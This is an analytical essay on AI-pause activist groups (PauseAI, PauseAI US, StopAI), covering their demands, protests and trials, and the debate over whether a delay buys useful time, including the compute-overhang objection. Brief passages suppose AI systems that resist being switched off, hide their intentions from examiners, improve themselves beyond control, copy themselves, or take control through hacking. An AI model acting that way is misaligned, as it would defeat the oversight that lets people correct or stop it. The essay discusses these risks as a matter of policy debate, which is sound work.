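# How PauseAI and other activist groups argue that delaying AI buys valuable time

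## The groups, their demands and their protests

PauseAI, PauseAI US and StopAI are activist groups that want governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. The oldest dates from 2023. Their arguments often use a few technical terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI systems at a given time. Compute is the processing power used to train or run AI, and researchers measure a training run's total compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers or users intend. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks.

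The groups fear that superintelligence will arrive before anyone has solved alignment. Engineers train a frontier model on vast amounts of data and then test how it behaves, rather than writing its goals into it directly. Good behaviour in a test is weak evidence of how a system will behave once it is more capable than its testers. If such a system pursued a goal that humans stood in the way of, nobody could count on being able to switch it off. StopAI's published proposal compares the danger to the way humans have driven many less intelligent species extinct. PauseAI also worries that, even if alignment were solved, whichever company or country controlled a superintelligence would hold far too much power.

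### Founders, demands and the law

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), the name comes from an open letter published that March by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit. The letter asked AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The institute is now PauseAI's largest funder, though the sums are small. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a 2026 essay that also appeals for money, da Rui and Fournes write that PauseAI had run on less than $600,000 since 2023, across more than fifteen countries. Maxime Fournes now leads the organisation, and Meindertsma sits on its board.

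PauseAI US is a separate organization led by Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and used to work on wild animal welfare at a think tank. In The Inside View's interview *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she defined a pause as a global, indefinite halt to training any model that takes significantly more resources than existing models did. The pause would not have to be permanent, as Elmore said she would stop campaigning if somebody solved safety.

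Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, both previously involved in PauseAI, launched StopAI in 2024 after a quarrel over tactics (the group's own press releases list a third co-founder, Derek Allen). They wanted to break the law in protest, and Elmore refused to allow it. "I kicked them out," she told Goldman. PauseAI US makes its volunteers sign an agreement to stay non-violent and obey the law, according to a statement reproduced in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. StopAI also forbids violence, but it treats sit-ins, roadblocks and barricades as its main tools.

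StopAI goes much further and demands a permanent ban on general-purpose AI, arguing that no experiment could ever prove such a system safe for good. Under its proposal, governments would shut down all work on the technology, destroy every existing model at or above the level of GPT-4, and disband the companies that exist to build such models. StopAI would also outlaw AI-generated text, images, audio and video. It proposes a new US agency to oversee AI, staffed only by people who believe that controlling a superintelligence is impossible.

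StopAI would first cap training at 10^25 FLOP, roughly what GPT-4 took, and then lower the cap to 10^12, a figure that looks like a mistake. It justifies the lower figure by comparison with Watson, the IBM computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and ran at 80 teraFLOPS. But that is a speed in operations per second, while the cap limits the total number of operations, so Watson would have reached it in an eightieth of a second. Taken literally, the cap would forbid practically every neural network in use, including the narrow tools that StopAI says it wants to allow.

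### What PauseAI would have governments do

The wording of PauseAI's plan has changed more than its substance. In the version of 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) asked for a halt to training any system more powerful than GPT-4 until developers had learned to make such systems safe and the public had a democratic say over them. All members of the United Nations would sign a treaty and set up an AI safety agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Developers would need the agency's approval for every deployment and for every new training run above a certain size. PauseAI suggests a threshold of one billion parameters, the numbers in a model that training adjusts.

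A much higher line marks the pause itself. Above it, nobody could train a general AI system without a guarantee of safety. A model crosses that line if it meets any one of three conditions:

- it has more than 10^12 parameters;
- its training uses more than 10^25 FLOP;
- its developers can expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

PauseAI's plan does not cover narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. The group accepts that alignment may be unsolvable, in which case the training ban would be permanent.

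Four months later, PauseAI's proposal no longer mentioned GPT-4. The version dated 4 February 2025 calls for a "temporary pause" on "the most powerful general AI systems" (PauseAI, 2025). It keeps the first two limits and replaces the third with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across dozens of academic subjects. GPT-4 scored about 86%, so the threshold was effectively unchanged. The plan for getting a treaty changed more. PauseAI had concluded that the international AI summits were producing nothing binding, and it now wanted a faster process that includes the United States and China and that no single country can veto.

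By 2026 da Rui and Fournes were describing the demand without a number, as a pause on "advanced general-purpose AI development" under a binding treaty. They call the pause an instrument and say PauseAI would back a better one if it appeared.

The vagueness is understandable, because the old limit no longer means what it did in 2023. A halt at GPT-4 was then a halt at the frontier. Many models have since passed that level, so the same limit would now forbid training systems weaker than ones the public already uses. Unlike StopAI, PauseAI does not ask anyone to destroy existing models, so a company might keep running a strong old model while the law stopped it from training a weaker new one. The capability test is also the hardest of the three to apply. Inspectors can count chips and estimate FLOP, but a test score exists only after training, and better methods keep allowing smaller runs to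 reach the 86% mark. Elmore's version, which covers anything well beyond the models of the day, avoids this problem because the limit rises with each year that passes without a pause.

PauseAI recognizes that cheaper training threatens a pause. It expects that training a superintelligence may one day cost only a few thousand dollars, so it suggests limits on publishing more efficient algorithms and on improving hardware.

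### The protests

PauseAI's first protest, in May 2023, brought a handful of people to Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Elmore's first protest was later that year at Meta's building in San Francisco, where she counted 25 people. It opposed the company's practice of releasing its language models for anyone to download. Activists held seven protests around the world before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that autumn, to keep the meeting focused on safety. Elmore's, in a San Francisco park, drew less press than the one at Meta. She guessed that a company makes a clearer opponent than a summit in another country, which was partly why she chose OpenAI for her next protest, in February 2024.

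StopAI also targeted OpenAI, calling a sit-in at the company's entrance gate for 21 October 2024. In its press release, StopAI claimed that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of human-level AI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. One of the organisers was more modest in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), writing that a barricade could be a nuisance to OpenAI and draw attention, but that stopping AI would take many communities acting together.

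In the best-known blockade, on 22 February 2025, members locked a steel chain through the handles of OpenAI's front doors and sat down in front. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*, so the blockade must have disrupted very little work. Police told the protesters they could continue from the public sidewalk a few feet away. They refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain, according to the SF District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business After Chaining Doors*.

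In 2025, PauseAI accused Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, of breaking promises to the public and organised a protest over them. PauseAI's British chapter wrote an open letter to DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, which 60 policymakers signed. StopAI repeatedly targeted OpenAI. StopAI (2025) announced a two-hour protest there for 25 July under the slogan "Stop AI, Or We're All Gonna Die!" In September, three people went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*. One of them, Reichstadter, was outside Anthropic.

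In November 2025 a member of StopAI's defence team walked on stage at a San Francisco theatre and served OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a subpoena to testify at the activists' trial. Later that month StopAI accused Kirchner of assaulting a fellow member and said it feared he might get a weapon and use it against AI company employees. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices on 21 November after threats that the authorities attributed to him. He missed a court hearing the same day and was still missing the following April. StopAI says it removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter from the group in 2025. Police arrested Reichstadter again outside OpenAI in December 2025 for allegedly defying a judge's order to stay away.

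Only one of the blockade defendants has stood trial so far. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired computer science teacher, called Stuart Russell, a well-known AI researcher at Berkeley, as an expert witness, but the jury convicted her on all four misdemeanour counts. The judge threw out the count of interfering with a business, citing free speech, and sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she had to serve seven, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. She began her term on 14 August 2026 and is apparently the first person to go to jail for an anti-AI protest, IBTimes UK reports in *Regain Your Humanity* (2026). About 20 people came to the press conference where StopAI announced the sentence. By then the group had begun to shift its protests from company offices to City Hall.

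PauseAI's protests grew larger. In February 2026, about 300 people marched in London from OpenAI's offices to those of Google DeepMind and Meta, in what PauseAI called the largest AI safety protest to date. Groups concerned with the present-day harms of AI helped organise the march.

Newer organisations have also taken up the demand. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and labour unions launched Irreplaceable in August 2026. On 20 October, it held a national walkout calling for a "freeze" on AI development until Congress and the public could set rules. Activists rallied across 50 American cities and campuses, but KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) counted only about two dozen at OpenAI. They carried signs about water, data centres and the power of technology companies.

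A month later, on 21 November, PauseAI marched in London again, from the BBC to Downing Street. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reported hundreds of marchers in *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* (2026), while Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, put the figure at around 1,000. Even the lower figure is consistent with growth since February, but it does not establish it.

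### From protest to policy

Da Rui and Fournes argue that activists can help slow down companies with billions of dollars by showing politicians that the public supports them. They write that at a PauseAI conference in the European Parliament in February 2026, the MEP Saskia Bricmont shared their position but asked for more public support. On their account, she needed voters who would notice what she did more than she needed a better argument. Following the sociologist Charles Tilly, they hold that politicians respond to a movement's worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment, and they treat a march as a way to display these. They think a clumsy letter from a constituent works too, because it shows that somebody cared enough to write.

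Elmore also describes a way to influence the companies' own staff. She compares the AI safety world to a world where climate activists and oil executives date each other and go to the same parties. She says outsiders cannot believe the danger is real when the people warning of it work for the firms creating it. She thinks large protests can create a stigma, and she tells people who care about safety not to work for these companies. If enough people listened, the labs would lose some of their researchers and much of their respectability.

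The remaining mechanism is readiness for a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to alarm everyone. Many of Elmore's colleagues expect one and would rather wait for it. She replies that lasting movements do not arise on their own and that someone has to build the network beforehand. Da Rui and Fournes work on the same assumption. They tested a rapid-response system once, when Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model.

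StopAI cites research by the political scientist Erica Chenoweth on non-violent campaigns against governments. According to this research, movements that mobilise 3.5% of a population, or about 12 million people in the United States, very often win. The research is about overthrowing regimes, so it is a poor match for a campaign over technology policy. StopAI partly admits this when it says that it cites the figure only to show the power of peaceful protest.

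Polls are the groups' best evidence that such numbers are conceivable. PauseAI cites polls in which 64% to 69% of Americans support a pause. StopAI relies on 2023 surveys by the AI Policy Institute, a US think tank. In one of them, 63% chose the answer "Yes, regulators should aim to actively prevent AI superintelligence", and 67% agreed that "we should restrict how powerful models can become", even at the risk of American companies falling behind China. These answers are three years old, and they show what people pick from a list when a pollster raises the subject, not whether they would vote on it. Da Rui and Fournes would probably agree, since they complain that concern without organisation puts almost no pressure on anyone.

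One criticism is that protests of this size change little. In three and a half years, PauseAI has grown from a handful of people to a crowd of 1,000 at most. The 1982 nuclear freeze march, which Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* invokes, brought a million people to Central Park. Da Rui and Fournes concede that countries agreed to a moratorium on human cloning without a strong political constituency behind it, which suggests that expert consensus can be enough. They answer that companies and governments have far stronger incentives to pursue AI than they had to pursue cloning. That seems right, but it is also a reason to doubt that a few thousand volunteers can outweigh those incentives.

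PauseAI can point to some results. After the Brussels conference, Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two lead negotiators on the EU's AI Act, suggested conditional restrictions on development beyond certain levels of capability. Google DeepMind had not given the British government's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, but it did give access to Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the open letter. It isn't clear that PauseAI made the difference in either case, and both accounts come from an organisation that was raising funds. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, which is close to what the groups want. But by then employees of the leading labs were saying publicly that AI might kill everyone, and the bill's sponsors could just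 as easily have taken the idea from them as from the protests.

Other critics think the protests do harm. In April 2026 a 20-year-old man allegedly tried to firebomb Altman's home. He had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server, and PauseAI says none of them explicitly called for violence. He had also asked on StopAI's forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and StopAI told him it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long followed the groups, told Goldman that constant talk of extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame such acts on the mere existence of the groups, and warned that ignoring people's concerns can also feed extremism. PauseAI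 lists association with violence among the ways its movement could fail, and says the damage would be "catastrophic" if it did not react fast.

The argument from readiness is harder to judge, because a network built for a future crisis cannot be tested until the crisis comes. Elmore worries that the next warning shot will be "the shot", the disaster itself, which would leave the network no chance to act. In that case, the groups would need to have won enough public support in ordinary times, and the turnout figures are least encouraging on that point.

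## What the groups say the extra time is for

The groups want a pause because of what researchers, governments and the public could do during it, since a pause would not make AI safer by itself. They also want one because people might find out in that time that nobody can build a safe superintelligence.

### The uses of a delay

The groups want the extra time first for alignment research. Meindertsma made the case in a 2023 article with Otto Barten, who runs the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that informs the public about threats to human survival. They don't trust the research to keep up on its own. People usually solve hard problems by trial and error, but an AI as good as humans at AI research could improve itself repeatedly until it was far beyond anyone's control, and people might not get a second try. They want the alignment problem "decisively solved" before anyone takes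 that risk. In 2023, the labs could not reliably make even their existing models do what anyone wanted.

Elmore thinks a pause could also bring more people and money to AI safety. She told The Inside View that only a marginal community worked on it before 2017, and that the field might do far better with the kind of backing physicists had for the Manhattan Project.

Solving alignment would still leave open whose wishes a superintelligence should follow. Barten and Meindertsma doubt that Sam Altman and a textile worker in Bangladesh want the same things from it, and they aren't sure that any existing political system could control something so powerful. So they also want time for laws and institutions. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *Holly Elmore on Pausing AI, Hardware Overhang, Safety Research, and Protesting*, Elmore says that if AI takes most jobs, societies will need another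 way to give people a stake in their communities. She fears that a rushed change could leave some groups disenfranchised for generations.

Elmore would welcome much less than a pause for this purpose. American federal agencies must assess the likely environmental effects of certain construction projects before work starts, which takes 3.4 years on average. She argues that a few years of similar paperwork for AI would be immensely valuable when some experts expect a catastrophe within five years. The value of that delay depends on whether people use it to make AI safer. Companies could spend years on paperwork without anyone learning how to align a model, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that box-ticking could crowd out real work on safety.

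The groups also want the public's consent. PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks* says the pause should last until there is a broad democratic and technical consensus that developers know how to proceed safely. Elmore would take perhaps a century to try every safe way of answering the question. If humanity then voted to accept the remaining risk, she would feel much better about going ahead. She doesn't explain how to hold such a vote. Polls give a rough idea of current American opinion. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* reports that 64% of Americans think nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

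### Until it is safe, or never

Elmore accepts that the research may fail. She told The Inside View that if fifty years went by without progress, people might conclude that the technology was inherently risky and try not to build it.

StopAI was still calling for a permanent global ban in January 2026 (StopAI, 2026). It thinks we already know enough to decide on one, because no experiment could ever prove that the AI systems it wants banned would stay safe.

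Taken alone, this argument would also rule out aeroplanes and vaccines, since no experiment can show that they will stay safe forever either. People use both because failures are rare and the rest of humanity survives them. StopAI therefore also needs the premise that one failure of a superintelligence could kill everyone. That premise is plausible, but it supports demanding a very low risk. A permanent ban follows only if nobody can ever get the risk low enough.

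PauseAI's condition for resuming development is not entirely clear. The group asks for a consensus that developers know how to build frontier models safely, but it also says on the same page that development should resume when "provably safe" AI becomes possible. These standards differ because scientists could agree that a system was safe enough without proof. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, doubts that anyone could meet a strict standard of proof within decades, or perhaps centuries, because the main worry is that an AI would hide its intentions even under close examination. If PauseAI means proof, its pause could be hard to distinguish from StopAI's ban.

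The group says it can prevent a pause from dragging on by stating clearly when development should resume. Elmore is less willing to do that. She says that nobody knows the answer yet, and that companies should have to give the public a reasonable guarantee of safety rather than expect a list of criteria from it. She is right about who should carry the burden of proof, but whoever drafts the treaty will still have to specify criteria for resuming.

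The difference between the two positions matters most if the delay fails and somebody builds superintelligence anyway. On PauseAI's view, the time was still well spent if researchers learned how to make the superintelligence less dangerous. StopAI holds that nobody could control it, however long the research had gone on. If so, a ten-year delay would give everyone alive up to ten more years, which is worth a great deal, but it would not improve their chances of survival afterwards.

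### Why the groups want to start now

PauseAI credits Stuart Russell with the rule that when a deadline is uncertain, people should act as if the earliest possible deadline were the real one. StopAI similarly argues that no harm is done if five years pass without human-level AI, but that if such a system arrives in a year or two and nobody has acted, it will be too late to switch it off.

This argument is incomplete because the earliest possible deadline is always close. Following the same rule would have meant pausing in 2019, and the rule leaves out the downsides of pausing early. PauseAI concedes this when it says that the risks need to be balanced against those downsides. Its practical reasons for haste are better. A treaty could take many years to agree, and the longer people wait, the more money investors will put into AI and into lobbying against a pause.

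Scott Alexander summarised the case for waiting to pause in *Pause For Thought*, his Astral Codex Ten review of a 2023 debate about pausing AI. The argument is that alignment researchers do better work when they have more advanced models to experiment on, so if the world is only going to pause for six months, it should choose the six months just before somebody invents dangerous AI. Alexander calls this a surgical pause, but notes that we might not know when dangerous AI is close.

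In the same debate, an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab proposed a conditional pause that partly avoids this problem. Governments would pass a law in advance requiring developers to stop once their models reached a set score on tests of dangerous abilities. One possible trigger is a model that can do 80% of the steps needed to copy itself and survive without human help, each with 80% reliability. Developers could continue only after showing that the danger would not arise. The researcher argues that such a law should attract wider support than a halt at GPT-4 because almost anyone can agree not to build a clearly dangerous system. Stronger evidence of danger should also make people willing to pause for longer.

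Elmore calls the idea of starting a pause at the perfect time "crazy". She compares it to braking just before a cliff when nobody knows where the cliff is, and argues that anyone who could locate it would already have solved much of the safety problem. She would rather stop early and leave a safety margin, because if the world stops one step short of a dangerous model, anyone who breaks the rules and gets enough chips can build one.

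This is a strong reply to the surgical pause, but a conditional pause can answer it if the trigger is low enough. The anonymous researcher suggests one that would leave only a tiny risk of stopping too late. A low trigger would also provide some margin for error, and campaigners could start asking for the law today. Elmore isn't entirely opposed to triggers. She told The Inside View that banning models that could, for example, run a town on their own would be a fairly good outcome. Much of the remaining disagreement is over whether tests can be trusted. Elmore thinks people trust them far too much, since testers mostly just ask a model questions and can easily miss something.

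### The Ilya threshold

PauseAI's *Why we might have superintelligence sooner than most think*, written in 2024, places the danger point roughly at an "Ilya threshold", named after OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. An AI crosses it when it becomes better at AI research than someone like him. It could then improve itself, perhaps over weeks of retraining or perhaps within minutes. PauseAI wrote that AI could not yet hack better than the best hackers or do AI research as well as the best researchers, and that either ability would bring a new level of risk. StopAI puts its own "cliff edge" at the point where AI can match the best researchers at AI research.

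The two signs point to different dangers, and only the second relates directly to the Ilya threshold. Barten and Meindertsma list hacking among the ways a superintelligence might take control, but an AI could be a superhuman hacker and do a great deal of damage without being able to improve itself.

PauseAI describes that threshold in two ways. The higher bar is being better at AI research than Sutskever. The much lower one is making "meaningful contributions" to AI's algorithms and architectures, which PauseAI thought would probably be enough for self-improvement. Some time after OpenAI revealed its o3 model in December 2024, StopAI wrote that AI already matched the median human expert on AI research tasks, and that o3 ranked 175th among the world's programmers. Models have improved a great deal since then, so AI has probably cleared the lower bar. Scores on set tasks are weaker evidence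 about the higher one, because great research also depends on choosing which problems to work on.

If AI has cleared the lower bar, it did not set off an intelligence explosion within minutes. That is mildly encouraging for a conditional pause, which works only if tests reveal danger before it is too late.

The same progress shrinks Elmore's cushion. She told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that if the world were very close to a dangerous model, a pause might be the wrong policy, and it might be better to closely monitor whoever was nearest to building one. She meant this as a reason to pause soon, but anyone who makes her argument today has to say how much of the cushion is left.

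### Whether safety research needs frontier models

If researchers need ever stronger models to make progress on alignment, a pause would deprive them of those models. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, thought that alignment work done before capable models existed was worse than useless because it led the field into dead ends. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which spent years on theory, was disappointed with some of its own results. Elmore thinks this was partly because the institute was a small group working in isolation on something the public didn't take seriously.

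PauseAI answers the objection by proposing that regulators approve certain training runs, so that researchers can learn from bigger systems "if we can assure their safety". This is somewhat circular, because researchers would learn the least about dangerous models from the runs they could most easily show to be safe. PauseAI's fallback is to use other technologies to make humans more intelligent, but that would presumably take decades.

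Elmore questions whether researchers need stronger models. She says they don't yet understand how the smallest models work, so they could start there. They could also look for new designs that are safe from the outset. She compares building a more powerful model to see whether it is dangerous to clearing a minefield by walking across it. She also suspects that lab employees favour this kind of research because it is enjoyable and makes their companies billions, which may be true but doesn't show whether they are wrong to favour it.

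The objection is weaker than it was in 2023, when a pause would have left researchers with nothing better than GPT-4. PauseAI doesn't ask anyone to delete existing models, so a pause now would leave researchers with much stronger ones and probably years of experiments to run. StopAI's ban, however, would take away existing models as well.

### What a delay costs

Barnett mainly worries that a pause would not end. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that governments would hold back advanced AI for more than a decade with no fixed end date. Some moratoriums are short, such as the one biologists adopted in 1974 on combining DNA from different organisms, but others last. Germany halted nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident in 2011, then made the halt part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. Barnett expects the benefits of extra research time to shrink as a pause goes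 on, while the drawbacks grow.

One of those drawbacks is enforcement. In 2023 Barnett estimated that training a human-level AI might eventually take only about 10^24 FLOP, which then cost roughly $1 million, and the price of computing had halved every two or three years since 1945. A lasting pause would therefore have to restrict ordinary computers and the publication of research, which he thinks would probably require a global police state. The researcher who proposed the conditional pause replies that it would be much easier for governments to ban research and better hardware directly. Alexander thinks the worry is silly, because voters would abandon a treaty as soon as it threatened their laptops. He thinks even a total stop would buy only a few decades.

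Bostrom considers the lives lost during a delay. About 170,000 people die every day, and an aligned superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases, so he compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. If people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, building it immediately raises their life expectancy unless the chance of extinction is above about 97%. When he allows for safety research that lowers the risk over time, the best delay is usually a few years at most. He suggests moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment, when researchers can test the real system and use it in their work. He assumes that safety research would advance quickly during that pause, which Elmore would dispute.

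About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people, or 0.75%, die each year. If, for example, superintelligence would prevent every death unless it caused extinction, a year's delay would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.75 percentage points to break even for people now alive. A smaller cut is enough if the risk is already high, because some of those who die during the wait would have died in the catastrophe anyway. The break-even cut is 0.6 points at a starting risk of 20% and just under 0.4 points at 50%.

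Bostrom's basic model makes waiting look more expensive than this. He assumes that 2.5% of people die each year, because he works backwards from an average of 40 years left to live and treats the death rate as constant. The real rate is less than a third of that, since most people now alive are far from old age. His formula says to launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is the speed at which research reduces the risk. Suppose that the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. With Bostrom's death rate, the best time to launch is after about eight months, at a risk of nearly 19%. With a death rate of 0.75%, it is after about eleven years, at a risk of 6%. The true answer is somewhat shorter than eleven years, because people now alive would age and die faster as the wait went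 on. Even so, the case for a pause of several years can survive on Bostrom's own terms.

Counting future generations makes a delay look better still. If extinction would also prevent 100 billion future lives, and those count equally, the break-even figure drops from 0.75 points to less than 0.06. Bostrom leaves future people out of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and says in the preface that he put that analysis off for later work. When a critic in the paper's LessWrong discussion called the calculation nearly irrelevant to policy, Bostrom replied that he would not defend looking only at existing people as the correct view all things considered. Two decades earlier, he had argued that, for a utilitarian, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of over ten million years. Barnett objects that this reasoning treats existing people as replaceable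 and assumes that the civilisation at the end of the wait would be as valuable as the one we could build now.

If alignment research stalls, delaying AI does not improve safety. Each further year of delay means another 60 million deaths, and the world stays exposed to other dangers. Alexander put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but he thought that without AI the chance of catastrophe or social collapse within a century was above 50%. He expects those dangers to take a few generations to reach crisis level, so they are a much stronger argument against a fifty-year pause than against a five-year one.

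A stalled pause could also be hard to end. Bostrom thinks a moratorium is more likely to become permanent if it comes out of a mass movement that stigmatises the idea of superintelligence, and stigma is one of the things Elmore hopes protests will create. StopAI would be content with a permanent moratorium, but PauseAI would not, so PauseAI needs a way to tell whether the research is still making progress and a test for when it has finished.

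## The objection that AI would leap ahead when a pause ended

Chips and algorithms would probably improve during a pause, and companies could use all of the improvement at once when the pause ended. People in the debate call this unused potential an overhang. Critics fear that releasing it suddenly would be more dangerous than never pausing.

### Why a leap could be worse than steady progress

PauseAI quotes the best-known version of the objection on its website, from Belrose's *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023). Belrose argues that governments are unlikely to pause chip research along with AI because so many other products use the same chips. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021. If that rate continued through a ten-year pause, companies could train models with 16 times as much compute for the same money as soon as the pause ended.

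Belrose thinks almost all the risk of a catastrophe from misaligned AI comes from sudden jumps of this kind. When each model is only slightly more capable than the last, researchers can find and correct its faults, and use older, well-tested models to help check it. After a jump, their experience with earlier models might be a poor guide, and they would have less time to notice that something was wrong. Belrose also doubts that governments would lift a pause carefully, because she expects the decision to become a culture war issue with little connection to the state of safety research.

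People who are more sympathetic to a pause share the worry. Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that a six-month pause would replace gradual progress with one giant jump, since it would barely slow algorithms and wouldn't slow chips at all. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, would have paused AI worldwide in 2023 if it had been up to him. But in *We're Not Ready* (2023) he warned that a ban on large training runs alone might end in "extraordinarily fast progress" and a more intense international race. (Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.)

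### How large the leap could be

On Belrose's figures, a pause of D years multiplies the compute a dollar buys by 2^(D/2.5). Chips have recently improved faster than that. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard kept by the research group Epoch AI, performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023, doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate, a five-year pause would multiply compute per dollar by about 7 instead of 4, and a ten-year pause by about 54 instead of 16. But Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* shows almost no improvement until mid-2024, then a rapid rise as buyers moved to a new generation of Nvidia chips. Belrose's slower rate is still a reasonable guess for a long pause, because the faster one is based on only three years of data.

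Algorithms probably matter more. With better training methods and better data, developers need less compute to reach the same level of capability. Nobody knows quite how fast this happens:

- Gundlach and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), estimate a threefold gain each year, based on the falling cost of running open models.
- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year for training, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.
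- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looks at the cheapest model to reach each level of capability and gets the figure in its title.

The table uses the threefold rate, which is towards the cautious end, and assumes that a pause slows neither trend.

| Length of pause | Gain from chips (doubling every 2.5 years) | Gain from algorithms (3× a year) | Both together |
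|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 4 | 243 | about 970 |
| 10 years | 16 | about 59,000 | about 945,000 |
| 20 years | 256 | about 3.5 billion | about 890 billion |

The bottom row is unreliable, since a trend this steep is unlikely to last for twenty years. But the top row is still troubling, because even if governments froze chip research and nothing else, a 243-fold gain would build up during a five-year pause.

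Elmore has taken the objection more seriously for algorithms than for chips. She told The Inside View that algorithmic progress was the "most serious technical objection" to a pause. Later, on the Future of Life Institute Podcast, she called the overhang argument "pretty overblown", mainly because she expected chip production to fall. When the host suggested that algorithms might keep improving anyway, she said she wasn't an expert on them.

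### Further behind, but moving faster

Even after a leap of 970 times, a company that came out of a five-year pause with its old budget would be far behind where it would have been without the pause. The compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI, because companies keep spending more as well as buying better chips. With a further threefold gain a year from algorithms, the total growth is fifteenfold a year, or about 760,000 times over five years without a pause. The objection is therefore only about how abruptly progress would resume.

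At fifteenfold a year, a 970-fold leap equals about two and a half years of ordinary progress. If dangerous AI was five years away when a five-year pause began, it would arrive after about seven and a half years. The world would gain two and a half years overall. Researchers would get five extra years with the old models but lose two and a half years of working with the models in between. Elmore would happily make that trade and Belrose would not, because they disagree about how much safety research depends on stronger models.

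The trade-off is worst if dangerous AI is less than two and a half years away when the pause starts, because the first large training run afterwards could go straight past the danger point. Dangerous AI would still arrive later than it would have without a pause, but nobody would have seen the intermediate models that might have served as a warning.

*Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a LessWrong post drafted in August 2023, points out that the objection also depends on how fast AI would have progressed without a pause. If AI would have passed through the last stages before superintelligence in a year or two anyway, researchers would have had little time with the models from those stages, and so little to lose. Companies would also need time to use up an overhang. For example, a very large data centre takes about two years to build, although companies could start with the ones they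 already had.

Bigger budgets could make the leap larger. A commenter on the LessWrong post calculated that a three-year pause would end in a 32,000-fold jump, assuming that chips and algorithms would each improve 64-fold and that companies would double their spending every year. The figure for chips is far too high. At the current rate estimated by Epoch AI, chips would improve about 3.3-fold in three years. With algorithms improving threefold a year and spending still doubling, the total jump would be about 700-fold. The objection still holds, because that is close to two and a half years of ordinary progress after a three-year pause.

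### Whether chips would keep piling up

Elmore's main reply is that the calculation assumes nothing changes during a pause. AI data centres are by far the largest buyers of advanced chips, and she argues that manufacturers would not keep making chips nobody wanted. Other demand is limited, in her view, because there are "only so many Pixar movies". She also expects engineers to take other jobs and AI companies to lose funding.

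This argument was stronger in early 2024 than it is now. Data centres use chips to run models as well as to train them, and PauseAI would let companies keep running their existing models. Demand for AI chips was still outstripping supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, so manufacturers could lose many orders and still sell everything they made. A pause would probably slow the growth of chip production, but output might not fall. StopAI's ban would reduce demand much more, because it would also end the use of existing models.

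Even if chip production fell, companies would still have the chips they have already installed. The largest known data centre has as much computing capacity as 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. If a single training run could use all of that capacity at 40% of its top speed, it would pass PauseAI's limit of 10^25 FLOP in under five hours. The chips would be ready to use after a short pause, though they would age during a long one.

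Elmore also cites historical evidence from AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). Jeffrey Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a pause with an outside cause, followed by rapid catching up. He found one rough match, the land speed record, which stalled when the Second World War began, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Jet-powered cars broke the record repeatedly from 1963, but it never quite returned to the old trend.

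Heninger also compares AI with nuclear power. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s until stricter regulation reversed the trend. Supporters of nuclear power think relaxing the rules might cut costs by a factor of ten, not the factor of a million that the old trend would imply. It would therefore be odd to assume that AI must catch up fully with its earlier trend after a pause.
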